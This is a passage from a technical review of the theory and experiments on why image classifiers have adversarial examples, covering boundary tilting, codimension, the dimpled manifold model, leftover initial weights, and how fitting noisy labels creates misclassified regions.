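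They tested the idea with the images described earlier, whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. They replaced 5% of the images with noise, which no rule can classify better than chance, so the lowest possible test error was 2.5%. A regularised support vector machine (a linear classifier that looks for a wide margin) had a training error of 2.2% and tilted by 3% of a right angle. Without regularisation, it classified every training image correctly, including the noise, and tilted by 97% of a right angle. Its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like random noise, much like those for deep networks.

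In a test on MNIST's 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation, the tilt grew from 5% to 92% of a right angle as regularisation weakened. Test error was lowest at intermediate levels. At the three weakest levels, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the classifier relied increasingly on directions in which the digits vary little.

How well an ℓ2 penalty, or weight decay, limits the tilt depends on how the inputs are scaled, however. In the two-coordinate example, the tilted boundary gives v a weight of 20 and u a weight of 1, so the penalty on v is 400 times that on u. If v is first divided by its standard deviation, the same boundary needs a weight of only 0.2 on the rescaled coordinate, and the penalty on it falls to 0.04 times that on u. Tanay and Griffin observed this effect on MNIST. After they rescaled each pixel to the same spread and chose the regularisation that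 performed best, the test error was 1.2% and the tilt was 95% of a right angle. With whitening, which equalises the spread along every principal direction of the data, the test error was 1.5% and perturbations of around 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to change the prediction.

These two classifiers performed slightly better than those trained on raw pixels, so it is hard to equate tilt with textbook overfitting. Tanay and Griffin suspected that a nonlinear version of tilting affects deep networks, but they did not test this and said that nobody yet knew how to regularise such networks effectively.

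### Codimension: how many directions lead off the manifold

Tilting requires a direction in which the data hardly vary, and images have thousands of them. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) explains adversarial examples mainly by the number of these directions, called the codimension. A k-dimensional manifold in a d-dimensional input space has codimension d − k. To resist every perturbation of length up to ε, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. This tube has d dimensions, although the data have only k.

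Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that balls around training points can cover the data surface while filling only a small fraction of the tube around it. In one of their experiments, the two classes are flat 20 × 20 squares, 2 apart. Balls of radius 1 around a grid of 450 training points cover both squares. By their formula, the same balls fill at most 3.5% of the tube of radius 1 when the codimension is 100, and 0.7% when it is 500. A network can therefore classify every point in the balls correctly and still misclassify nearly all of the tube.

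They then trained networks adversarially on these squares, using perturbations of size up to 1. Smaller perturbations still fooled the networks, and the size needed fell as codimension rose. Increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 points made the networks more robust, but still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points, which made no errors under the attack.

The nearest-neighbour rule does well here because a point that moves straight off its own manifold moves away from the nearby training points of its class together, so one of them usually remains the closest. Let r be the shortest distance from the data to the set of points equally close to two classes. For budgets ε below r, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the rule is right throughout the tube if every point on the manifold has a training point within 2(r − ε). A classifier that is only known to be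 right within r of each training point needs a training point within r − ε for the same guarantee. For two flat manifolds with r = 1, ε = 0.5 and k = 20, their exact calculation shows that such a classifier needs about 18,000 times as many training points as the nearest-neighbour rule.

With clean labels, classes that do not overlap and a dense enough sample, a classifier can fit every training point exactly, as the nearest-neighbour rule does, and still have no misclassified region within the perturbation budget. An exact fit is therefore not enough to create the misclassified regions that the overfitting explanation relies on. The theorem does not cover wrong labels, which the nearest-neighbour rule would also assign to nearby points.

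Photographs are far from a dense sample, and the evidence from real data is weaker. On MNIST, perturbations with an ℓ∞ size of 0.5 reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy on the same perturbed images. But that attack had targeted the network, and an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier did fool it, though the altered digits had begun to look like the class they were mistaken for.

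Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of adversarial perturbations for networks trained on two concentric circles. At codimension 10, 97% of the perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular to the manifold, compared with about 41% of random directions. At codimension 500, 93% were, but almost every random direction is that close to perpendicular at that codimension. Perturbations of real images can also be mostly off the manifold simply because most directions are.

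Codimension gives a reason for the 2026 finding, described earlier, that less distortion per pixel is enough to fool image classifiers at higher resolution. Enlarging a photograph adds many input dimensions but presumably few new ways for real photographs to differ, which would increase the codimension.

### Clinging and dimpling

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed an explanation for why the boundary lies so close to the data. For red and blue training points scattered over a horizontal sheet, they claim that training pulls the boundary down until it lies almost flat along the sheet, rather than forming vertical walls between the red and blue areas. In their account, training then presses shallow dimples into the boundary so that it passes just below the red points and just above the blue ones.

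In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases, called clinging and dimpling. The boundary starts in a random position, and each correction for a misclassified point pushes it towards the manifold. The network then makes its score change steeply in the vertical direction, perpendicular to the manifold. This lets shallow dimples in the boundary separate neighbouring points of different classes, where vertical walls would need sharp bends. As a result, a tiny vertical step from a cat image crosses the boundary into a vast region of images that still look like cats but that the network classifies as something else. According to this model, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper.

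Shamir and colleagues observed this in a two-layer network with data on a line in the plane and on a plane in three dimensions. For a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image network) trained on CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell quickly in the first few passes through the training data, then fluctuated without falling further. That is consistent with the two phases but doesn't show the shape of the boundary.

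They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it, to compare directions on real images. The reconstructions form a surface that approximates the manifold. They restricted an iterative attack to directions along this surface or perpendicular to it. Perpendicular attacks needed perturbations only 1–3% longer than unrestricted attacks did, while attacks along the surface needed much longer ones. The perturbations along the surface also made visual sense, for instance by giving an aeroplane the colours of a bird.

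The table compares these results with those expected from a locally linear score whose steepest direction is random. The expected values depend only on the numbers of dimensions.

| Dataset | Dimensions of surface and input | On-surface distance, relative to unrestricted attack | Expected for a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
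| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

CIFAR-10 is the only dataset on which errors along the surface are farther away than expected by chance. The experiments are good evidence that the nearest errors are mostly off the surface. They are much weaker evidence for the model's second claim, that training makes the score especially steep in directions perpendicular to the surface, because a network whose score was not especially steep in those directions would give similar results.

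The surface is also only roughly approximated. The paper reports that CIFAR-10 test images were on average 7.88 from their reconstructions, while the nearest adversarial examples were only about 0.3 from the images. The reported mean squared error implies that the reconstructions were closer, at about 0.55, but that is still farther than the adversarial examples. "On the manifold" here means parallel to an estimated surface that the original image isn't on.

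In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) objected more broadly that neither the dimpled manifold nor the earlier accounts based on tilting and codimension rigorously explain why the same networks withstand random noise several times larger than an adversarial perturbation. The picture of a sheet in three dimensions is misleading here because the sheet has only one perpendicular axis, so most random steps move a point noticeably along it. The CIFAR-10 surface has 2,944 perpendicular directions, and a random step barely moves a point along the adversarial one. Shamir and colleagues named the transfer of adversarial examples between differently trained classifiers as the main problem their model left open.

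### Slopes left over from the initial weights

The boundary can lie close to the manifold even if training never pulls it there. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) concerns data on a flat manifold through the origin, and in this case a short calculation shows where the vulnerability can come from. The network's score is

s(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x)

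Each hidden unit j has a weight vector wⱼ, which a gradient step changes only by adding multiples of the training inputs. If these inputs all lie in a linear subspace, every change to wⱼ does too, and the part of wⱼ perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value. This part doesn't affect the score of any real input, so neither training error nor test error depends on it. But if an attacker adds a perturbation z perpendicular to the subspace, the score changes by the sum of aⱼ(wⱼ · z) over the active units.

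If a network has m hidden units with output weights aⱼ of ±1/√m, half of them active, and initial weights with a standard deviation of σ, the slope of its score off the subspace is roughly σ√((d − k)/2). With d = 3,072 input dimensions, a subspace of k = 128 dimensions and σ = 1/√3,072, the slope is about 0.7. A perpendicular step of about 1.4 can therefore take an input's score from 1 to zero. If the input's coordinates are of typical size 1, the step is less than 3% of the input's length of about 55.

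Halving the initial weights halves the leftover slope and doubles this distance, as long as the score at the input stays the same. An ℓ2 penalty works more gradually, multiplying every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. In the perpendicular directions, the data don't increase the weights again. At the settings Shamir and colleagues used for their synthetic data, a learning rate of 0.02 and a weight decay of 0.01, the part of the weights in those directions would halve about every 3,500 steps.

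The same reasoning fits Tanay and Griffin's MNIST results, in which even the least regularised support vector machine put no weight on directions in which the digits do not vary at all. They explained that a classifier needs some variation in the data to overfit. A support vector machine also penalises the length of its weight vector, which removes any weight that does not help to separate the data.

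Tilting and leftover weights both put errors off the surface where the data lie, but only tilting involves overfitting. A boundary tilts when the model uses low-variance directions to fit particular training points. Leftover weights do not reflect any training point, so cleaner labels or a looser fit would not remove them. Real images do not lie exactly in a linear subspace, so the calculation applies strictly only to directions in which the data never vary, such as an image corner that is black in every training example. Where the data vary slightly, both mechanisms may operate.

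### Errors on the manifold itself

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, constructed a dataset for which adversarial examples exist on the data manifold. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and each input's class is the sphere it lies on. An attack that keeps an input's distance from the centre fixed therefore keeps it on the same sphere and leaves its true class unchanged.

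They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, each used only once and correctly labelled. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. The restricted attack nevertheless found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The network had no wrong labels to fit and no repeated examples to memorise, so overfitting in the usual sense cannot explain these errors.

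Gilmer and colleagues proved that on this dataset, any classifier with a given error rate must have errors close by. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface is close to its equator, whichever way the equator runs. If the misclassified points form a single cap around a pole, which is the arrangement that keeps them farthest from everything else, even a cap containing 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator. With a misclassified share μ in n dimensions, the average distance to an error can be at most about

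Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of at most 0.10, and one in 10 million allows 0.23. Reducing the errors by a factor of 100,000 only slightly more than doubles the distance. Networks of very different sizes came close to this limit, so their errors were arranged about as favourably as possible.

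A simpler network with squared activations shows the effect of sample size. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 numbers, and the network classifies every point correctly if all 500 fall within a certain range. With unlimited fresh data, training found a perfect solution. With a million training points, the network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the 500 numbers were out of range (325 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a figure caption). The errors along different axes cancel out on a typical input, but an attacker can search for an input where they don't. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network at a perfect solution, further training reduced the average loss but produced adversarial examples within about 1,000 steps.

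Khoury and Hadfield-Menell objected that the spheres were undersampled. Even 50 million points leave large gaps on a 499-dimensional sphere, so errors in those gaps are not surprising. When they sampled the manifold densely in their own experiments, they found errors off it, which is compatible with the earlier finding of errors on the spheres. Whether images resemble the spheres depends on how many dimensions the image manifold has and how evenly the data spread across them.

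Gilmer and colleagues found that the geometry of MNIST does not force errors to be so close to the data. They cut through the data in a high-variance direction to construct a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of digits and was 6.59 away on average. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified only 0.7% of digits, but its errors were 1.3 away on average. A cut in a low-variance direction put 0.01% of digits on the wrong side, at an average distance of 0.084. So for digits, unlike points on a sphere, a small error rate can go with either distant or very close errors. How close a classifier's errors are depends on the directions it uses, as Tanay and Griffin had argued for linear classifiers.

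### Why random noise rarely finds the errors

The linear account had already shown that random noise rarely crosses a flat boundary, even a close one. Sutton and colleagues proved limits on how often it does, without assuming a low-dimensional manifold. In their simplest model, two classes are spread over balls of radius 1 in n dimensions, with centres 2ε apart and a flat boundary halfway between them. The balls overlap heavily. But in high dimensions, nearly all of each ball's points lie close enough to the plane through its centre, parallel to the boundary, to fall on the correct side of the boundary.

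If the points are uniformly distributed in the balls, ε is 0.05 and n is 10,000, the theorems give an error rate of at most about two in a million. At least 99.999% of points change class under some perturbation of length 0.1, but a random perturbation of up to that length causes an error with probability at most about three in 100,000. The boundary is the natural one for the two balls, so none of this comes from overfitting or from an unusually steep score. The model is less informative about why photographs have adversarial examples, because its classes are only 0.1 apart, while a photograph of an aeroplane is not a tiny change away from one of a cat.

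For images, they trained a separate network on each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Whenever an attack succeeded, they applied 2,000 random perturbations at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of the adversarial one. In the aeroplane-and-cat task, which they describe as broadly representative, most of the vulnerable images were still classified correctly under all 2,000 perturbations, even at ten times the length.

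This effect requires a gap between the data and the boundary. The part of a random perturbation that points straight at the boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the dimension n grows, so if typical points stay a fixed distance from the boundary, random perturbations eventually fail to reach it. Sutton and colleagues also simulated two half-balls that touch, which puts typical points only about 1/√n from the boundary. Random perturbations then caused a substantial share of errors at every dimension they tried. A small margin can therefore make a classifier look stable under random testing without protecting it from an attacker.

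Shamir and colleagues suggested that training with random noise would deepen the dimples and so make a network more robust, because random noise mostly points off the manifold. But in CIFAR-10 experiments by Sutton and colleagues, even large training noise did not significantly reduce the networks' vulnerability, and it greatly lowered their accuracy.

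## 2018–2022: fitted label noise as a source of misclassified regions

A classifier that fits a wrong label misclassifies that training point, whatever its architecture or training method. This error is on the data manifold, at an input that the data source produced, whereas tilted boundaries and leftover weights cause errors off the manifold. From 2018 onwards, theorists studied how much adversarial vulnerability fitted wrong labels guarantee, and experimenters added wrong labels to training sets to measure how much they cause. The experiments found far more vulnerability than the theorems can account for.

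### Errors that become dense as data accumulate

Belkin and colleagues proved in 2018 that a classifier can come as close as you like to the best possible test error and still have errors near every input. Their theorem concerns an interpolating classifier that is consistent, meaning that the probability that it disagrees with the Bayes classifier falls to zero as the training set grows. The theorem assumes that inputs can fall anywhere in a bounded region and that labels are noisy everywhere, so the probability of class 1 is strictly between 0 and 1 at every input. For any distance ε > 0, a large enough training set then makes it almost certain that every input is within ε of a point where the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier.

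The proof relies on the fact that a finite number of balls of radius ε can cover a bounded region. Each ball has some chance of receiving a training example, and each example has some chance of a wrong label, so with enough examples every ball almost certainly contains a mislabelled one. Because the classifier interpolates, it returns the wrong label at that point. Every input shares a ball with such a point and is therefore at most 2ε from a misclassified point.

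This part of the proof uses only interpolation and label noise. If the classifier is also consistent, the total probability of the errors goes to zero as the training set grows, which is possible if the misclassified region around each mislabelled point shrinks fast enough. Belkin and colleagues showed that interpolating classifiers can be consistent, for instance nearest-neighbour averages whose weights grow without limit close to a training point.

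Their simpler method shows how small the misclassified region around a wrong label can be. It divides the space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) with training points at the corners, and the score varies linearly inside each one. If one corner has a wrong label and the others are right, the prediction is wrong in 1/2ᵈ of a d-dimensional simplex. For the nearest-neighbour rule, the share is about 1/d. In ten dimensions, the linear method is wrong in about a thousandth of the simplex and the nearest-neighbour rule in about a tenth.

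The theorem makes the 2013 comparison with rational numbers precise. The errors of any one network still cannot be dense, but in a sequence of classifiers, each trained on a larger noisy dataset than the last, the largest gap between errors can shrink towards zero.

Trained networks probably do not meet the consistency condition. *Deep lifts* (2026) cites experiments in which the test error of models that interpolate noisy data typically levels off above the best possible error as the training set grows, a pattern called tempered overfitting. These models' errors still become dense, but the probability of an error does not shrink to zero.

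### How much data a given budget needs

The theorem shows that some training-set size is large enough but doesn't specify it. That size can be enormous in high dimensions. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed in a d-dimensional unit cube, 5% of training labels are wrong, and the classifier errs only at the mislabelled points themselves. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.1 can reach a mislabelled point only from within a cube of side 0.2 around it, whose volume is 0.2ᵈ. Making a quarter of all inputs vulnerable therefore requires at least 0.25/0.2ᵈ mislabelled points.

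In two dimensions, seven points could be enough. Ten dimensions require at least 2.4 million points, and therefore about 49 million training examples. Twenty dimensions require about 480 trillion training examples. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 would require even more, since it gives the attacker less room. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, so the density theorem has no practical use for photographs unless they are far more concentrated than these calculations assume.

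### A guarantee for clustered data

Two years later, Sanyal and colleagues assumed such concentration and derived a specific sample size. Their Theorem 1 assumes that much of the data lies in a limited number of balls, that no ball is too sparse, and that all points in a ball share the same true class. It also assumes that each training label is flipped independently with a fixed probability.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
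|---|---|---|
| K | number of balls | 100 |
| ρ | radius of each ball, in the norm of the attacker's budget | any |
| c₁ | lower limit on the share of all inputs that lie in at least one ball | 0.9 |
| c₂ | sets the lower limit on each ball's share of inputs, which is c₂/K | 0.9 |
| p | probability of a flipped label | 0.05 |
| δ | accepted risk that the guarantee fails | 0.05 |
| n | number of training examples | about 16,900 |

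The theorem requires

n ≥ K / (p · c₂) · ln(K/δ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all n labels then has an adversarial error of at least c₁ at a budget of 2ρ. In the example, the guarantee that at least 90% of inputs are vulnerable requires n to be at least 100/(0.05 · 0.9) · ln(2,000), or about 16,900.

The proof depends on the number of mislabelled points in each ball. Each ball receives at least 0.9% of the 16,900 examples, or about 152, and on average 7.6 of these have wrong labels. The chance that a particular ball has none is about 1 in 2,000, so the chance that at least one of the 100 balls has none is at most 5%. If a ball contains a mislabelled point, an attacker with a budget of 2ρ can reach it from anywhere in that ball, and the classifier is wrong there because it fits the wrong label.

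Much of the required sample size comes from requiring a wrong label in every ball. If the balls are equally likely and do not overlap, 2,000 examples put at least one wrong label in about 59% of them, which already makes 53% of inputs vulnerable. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the noise rate, so it rises to about 84,500 examples at 1% noise.

The theorem covers any interpolating classifier, so smoothing cannot help a model that still fits every label. But the condition on the data is hard to satisfy with photographs. At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255, the balls would have a radius of 4/255, so any two photographs in the same ball would differ by at most 8 colour steps at every pixel. Hardly any pairs of photographs are that similar, apart from near-duplicates.

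### Dropping the clusters

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, called the conditions of this theorem extremely strong and proved a version without them. They take any bounded region that contains a share μ of the data and let N be its covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover it. If the number of training examples is at least

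8N / (μ · p) · ln(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial error of at least μ/4 at a budget of ρ.

The factor of a quarter comes from halving twice. The proof keeps only the more common class in the region, which has at least half of the region's data. It then discards the balls that hold less than 1/(2N) of that class. There are at most N of these, so they hold no more than half of the class. Every remaining ball is dense enough to contain a mislabelled point, as in the earlier proof.

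The new formula is more general, but its guarantee is weaker. In the example with 100 balls, it requires about 147,000 examples instead of 16,900 and guarantees an adversarial error of 22.5% instead of 90%. It does better when the balls are very uneven, because a single sparse ball makes c₂ small, which increases the number of examples the older formula requires.

We can choose any region, so a dense part of the data can give a useful guarantee even when the data as a whole would not. Suppose 20% of inputs fall in one small cube that an attacker can cross within the budget, and the rest are spread over a high-dimensional space. One ball covers the cube, so with 5% label noise, about 3,000 examples guarantee an adversarial error of at least 5%.

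Without such a dense part, the requirement can't be met in practice. For inputs spread over the whole space of MNIST images and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the covering number is 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Paleka and Sanyal's rough estimate is larger, at 10⁷⁸⁴.

No proof can remove this limit for all classifiers and all data. Paleka and Sanyal showed this with points spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, where random points are far apart. A classifier can fit 1.01ᵈ noisy labels there and still have an adversarial error close to zero for ℓ2 budgets below a quarter of the sphere's radius. With 3,072 dimensions, 1.01ᵈ is about 19 trillion. The classifier follows the true rule everywhere except at the mislabelled points, and a random input almost never has one of those points within the attacker's budget. In this example, interpolating the noise barely raises test error or adversarial error.

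According to *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), Chen and colleagues proved in 2023 that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit benignly and still have near-optimal adversarial error when the perturbations are moderate. Fitted noise is therefore not always harmful, and the amount of harm depends on how closely the data are packed and on what the classifier does between the training points.

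### Adding wrong labels to MNIST

Sanyal and colleagues ran two sets of experiments on how wrong labels affect networks. In the simpler set, they picked a single 0 and a single 1 from MNIST. They made every training and test example by adding random Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each pixel of one of these two images. They created 4,000 training examples, flipped a chosen share of the labels, and trained a network with four fully connected layers, aiming for zero training error. They then attacked the network with 400 steps of projected gradient descent, which keeps the perturbation within a set limit, in this case an ℓ∞ norm of 64/255.

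When there was little pixel noise (small σ²), the examples of each digit were nearly identical, and the network could not fit the flipped labels. Its training error stayed high, but its test error and adversarial error were low. With more pixel noise, the network could tell individual examples apart and fitted every label. Test error then rose as the share of wrong labels increased, and adversarial error rose much faster. At σ² = 1, test error stayed very close to zero over a range of label noise rates while adversarial error jumped.

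Sanyal and colleagues took this as confirmation of Theorem 1, but the theorem's mechanism cannot operate at σ² = 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two noisy copies of the same image differ by more than the attacker's budget at about 86% of their pixels. An attacker therefore cannot move a test image close to a mislabelled training image, so the misclassified regions must extend far beyond the mislabelled points.

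A plausible reason is that the network can fit a wrong label only by responding to that example's own pixel noise, and an attacker can presumably exploit the same sensitivity by changing every pixel slightly. The effect would then be related to boundary tilting.

In the second set, Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to varying shares of the full MNIST training set and trained a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers for 60 epochs (passes through the data). At each attack budget, adversarial error again rose steeply with the share of random labels, while test error rose much more slowly. Since only the labels changed between runs, this is good evidence that fitting wrong labels causes vulnerability, at least when the wrong labels are random.

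The curves also suggest that the theorems describe the wrong process. Paleka and Sanyal examined similar curves for DenseNet-121, a 121-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. Adversarial error reached about 80% with 70% label noise and a perturbation budget of 0.001. It also reached about 80% with 10% noise and a budget of 0.004, about one colour step.

If attackers were reaching mislabelled points in k-dimensional data, a fourfold increase in the perturbation budget would offset a 4ᵏ-fold cut in label noise. Here it offset a sevenfold cut, so k would be about 1.4. CIFAR-10 photographs vary in many more ways than that. With a more realistic k, an only slightly larger budget would offset a sevenfold cut, because volume grows quickly with distance in high dimensions.

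### Errors that spread away from the wrong label

Paleka and Sanyal attributed the difference to the networks' inductive bias, their tendency to learn some fits rather than others that match the training data equally well. The classifier in the sphere example makes an exception for a single point. Networks may be unable to do this, or training may not lead them to.

They illustrated the effect with data on a horizontal line in the plane. One kind of classifier fits a mislabelled point by assigning the wrong class to that point alone. Another assigns the wrong class to a T-shaped region, whose stem meets the line at the mislabelled point and whose crossbar lies just above the line. The stem is infinitely thin, so random inputs on the line almost never land in it. But an attacker can move any input below the crossbar straight up into the wrong class.

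Suppose the line is 10 units long, the budget is 0.1 and there is one mislabelled point. The pointwise exception makes at most 2% of inputs vulnerable, those within 0.1 of the point. A crossbar that extends 3 units to each side makes 60% vulnerable. Even so, the two classifiers have the same training and test error.

The T connects label noise to the errors off the data manifold described earlier. The mislabelled example is on the manifold, but most of the misclassified region it creates is off the manifold, in directions where no data constrain the fit. Paleka and Sanyal describe the T as an illustration rather than an account of what networks do. They conjecture, but do not prove, that networks with one hidden layer suffer constant adversarial error once the size of the training set is polynomial in the number of dimensions and hidden units, instead of exponential in the number of dimensions.

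Sanyal and colleagues looked for a link between adversarial examples and particular wrong labels in the two-image task. They plotted the activations of the network's last hidden layer in two dimensions. Most adversarial examples appeared close to mislabelled training examples with the same true class and the same predicted class. For instance, attacked 0s that the network classified as 1s lay next to training 0s labelled as 1s.

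This clustering is in the network's internal representation, where inputs can be close together even when the images themselves are far apart, as the size of the pixel noise shows. The last layer also tends to group inputs by predicted class, so some clustering would appear even if wrong labels had no effect. Sanyal and colleagues judged the pattern from plots. A better test would compare the distance to mislabelled examples with the distance to correctly labelled examples of the predicted class.

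### Accepting training error to gain robustness

If fitting wrong labels creates vulnerability, a model that doesn't fit them should be more robust. Sanyal and colleagues proved that this can happen (Theorem 3), using a problem whose inputs are real numbers within 0.25 of certain whole numbers.

An input's true class depends on certain binary digits of the nearest whole number. The class is 1 if an odd number of those digits are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if those digits are the first and third from the right, 4 (100 in binary) is in class 1 and 5 (101) is in class 0. As before, some training labels are flipped at random.

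A learner restricted to rules of this kind must give 3.9 and 4.1 the same class because both round to 4, so it cannot fit both if one of them has a wrong label. With enough data, the rule that fits best gives the points around each whole number their majority label, which recovers the true rule. Its training error is about equal to the noise rate, but its test error is zero, and so is its adversarial error for any budget below a quarter of a unit.

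A learner that can mark out any collection of intervals as class 1 can make 3.9 a one-point exception, fitting every training label with zero test error. But by Theorem 1, every such perfect fit has an adversarial error of at least 10% if the training set is large enough for the budget. The restricted learner gives up perfect training accuracy but gains robustness.

The restriction works because the rules available to the learner include the true one but none that make an exception for a single point. Nobody knows how to restrict a network for photographs in this way, so people have to use the training procedure to discourage the network from fitting wrong labels.

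### Stopping before the network fits the noise

Networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones, so stopping early can leave much of the noise unfitted. In the two-image task, Sanyal and colleagues found that after 20 training iterations the network classified the correctly labelled examples well but had not yet fitted the mislabelled ones. It had many fewer adversarial examples then than at iteration 160, when it had fitted all the noise. They suggested that this may explain why several defences of the time benefited from early stopping. However, many other properties of a network, including the size of its weights, also change between those iterations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the wrong labels.

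*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tested a rule for when to stop training multilayer perceptrons, which are plain fully connected networks. The rule stops training when a measure of the network's complexity peaks. It worked when few labels were wrong but failed when many were. In the high-noise case, monitoring accuracy on held-out data worked better, even though the held-out labels were noisy too.

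Networks don't always interpolate noise. In the same experiments, no run with corrupted labels reached zero training error with Adam, a widely used training algorithm, and a constant learning rate. Runs with plain stochastic gradient descent or a gradually falling learning rate did. The theorems above cover only models that fit every label, so whether they apply can depend on the training algorithm and learning rate as well as the data.

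Another approach is to penalise memorisation directly. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds an output that predicts arbitrary labels from the network's features, which requires recognising individual training images, and penalises the network when this output succeeds. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% label noise, the penalty reduced the fitting of wrong labels, while training accuracy on intact labels stayed high. Test accuracy was highest at a penalty strength that clearly reduced this fitting. Large models can therefore leave much of the noise unfitted without losing test accuracy, and they would make a good test of whether leaving it unfitted also lowers adversarial error.

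### What adversarial training leaves unfitted

Sanyal and colleagues argued that adversarial training produces robust models partly because it avoids fitting wrong labels. They identified mislabelled images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 that ordinary networks had fitted, but that neither adversarially trained models nor models trained with TRADES, a related method that penalises changes in the prediction within the perturbation budget, had fitted. This is limited evidence, because the researchers looked for wrong labels only among the training examples that the robust models misclassified, and so would have missed any that those models had fitted.

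In a controlled experiment, Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's training images. An ordinary convolutional network fitted all the labels. An adversarially trained one, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 and 30 attack steps, misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels.

The adversarially trained network's training errors were almost all on randomised examples, but it still fitted most of the wrong labels. If the training set had the standard 60,000 images, about 9,000 received random labels. With ten classes, about 900 of these would have received their correct label by chance, leaving about 8,100 wrong ones. The network failed to fit at most 994 of them, so it fitted at least about 88%. If the training set had only 50,000 images, the share would be at least about 85%.

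Adversarial training therefore reduced the fitting of noise in this experiment but came nowhere near preventing it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which networks fitted adversarial examples with completely random labels, though how readily they did so depended on the training method. Failing to fit wrong labels therefore cannot fully explain why adversarially trained networks are robust. These networks may fit wrong labels but misclassify less of the surrounding region. Most MNIST digits are far apart compared with the largest perturbation the attack allows, so a network could in principle confine each mistake to the neighbourhood of one image.

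### Rare examples look like wrong labels

Some atypical training examples are correctly labelled, so ignoring them all can increase test error. A photograph of an unusual dog and a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" both differ from most other images with that label. Sanyal and colleagues argued that adversarial training cannot distinguish between the two and tends to leave both unfitted. Failing to fit the unusual dog can cause test errors because similar dogs may appear in the test set.

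They first measured how errors on unperturbed images increase when ResNet-50 networks are trained with larger ℓ2 budgets:

| Training budget | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.02% | 4.75% |
| 0.25 | 2.77% | 7.23% |
| 1.0 | 13.97% | 18.38% |

Sanyal and colleagues then used a score called self-influence, which measures how much less likely a model is to classify an example correctly if that example is left out of training. A high score means that the rest of the training data do not help the model classify the example. On CIFAR-10, training images that the adversarially trained model got wrong and the ordinary model got right had higher scores than typical images of the same class. In several cases, they could match one of these training images with a nearly identical test image that the adversarially trained model also got wrong.

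An artificial problem showed the same trade-off more clearly. The data lay in separate circles of different sizes in the plane, with one class per circle. Ordinary networks classified every circle correctly but left very narrow margins around many of them. Adversarially trained networks left wide margins around the large circles but misclassified some of the small ones. All the labels were correct, so label noise did not cause the ordinary networks' narrow margins.

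The 2025 survey distinguishes memorising wrong labels, which makes a model less robust, from memorising unusual but correct examples, which improves accuracy on clean data and hardly changes robustness. A method that could tell the two apart would therefore avoid much of the loss of robustness while keeping the gain in accuracy. Early stopping and adversarial training seem to limit both kinds of memorisation.

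### Random mistakes and human mistakes

The experiments with added noise used random labels, but real annotators do not make mistakes at random. To find out how much this matters, Paleka and Sanyal first compared random label flips with data poisoning, in which an attacker chooses which mislabelled examples to put in the training set. They proved that random flips do at least half as much damage as poisoning if the attacker at test time has double the perturbation budget and the training set is larger by a roughly logarithmic factor. For example, if the most damaging choice of mislabelled points leaves 60% of inputs within distance ρ of one of them, random flips in the larger training set leave at least 30% within 2ρ.

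Human labeling mistakes harmed adversarial robustness less than random label noise did. The CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N datasets contain the same images as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with new labels from human annotators. Paleka and Sanyal used the majority vote of three annotators per image, which differs from the original label for about 9% of CIFAR-10 and 40% of CIFAR-100. They trained ResNet-34 networks to interpolate the original labels, the human labels, and labels with random noise at the same rate as the human ones, and attacked them all with projected gradient descent.

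On both datasets, random noise led to higher adversarial error than human noise. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

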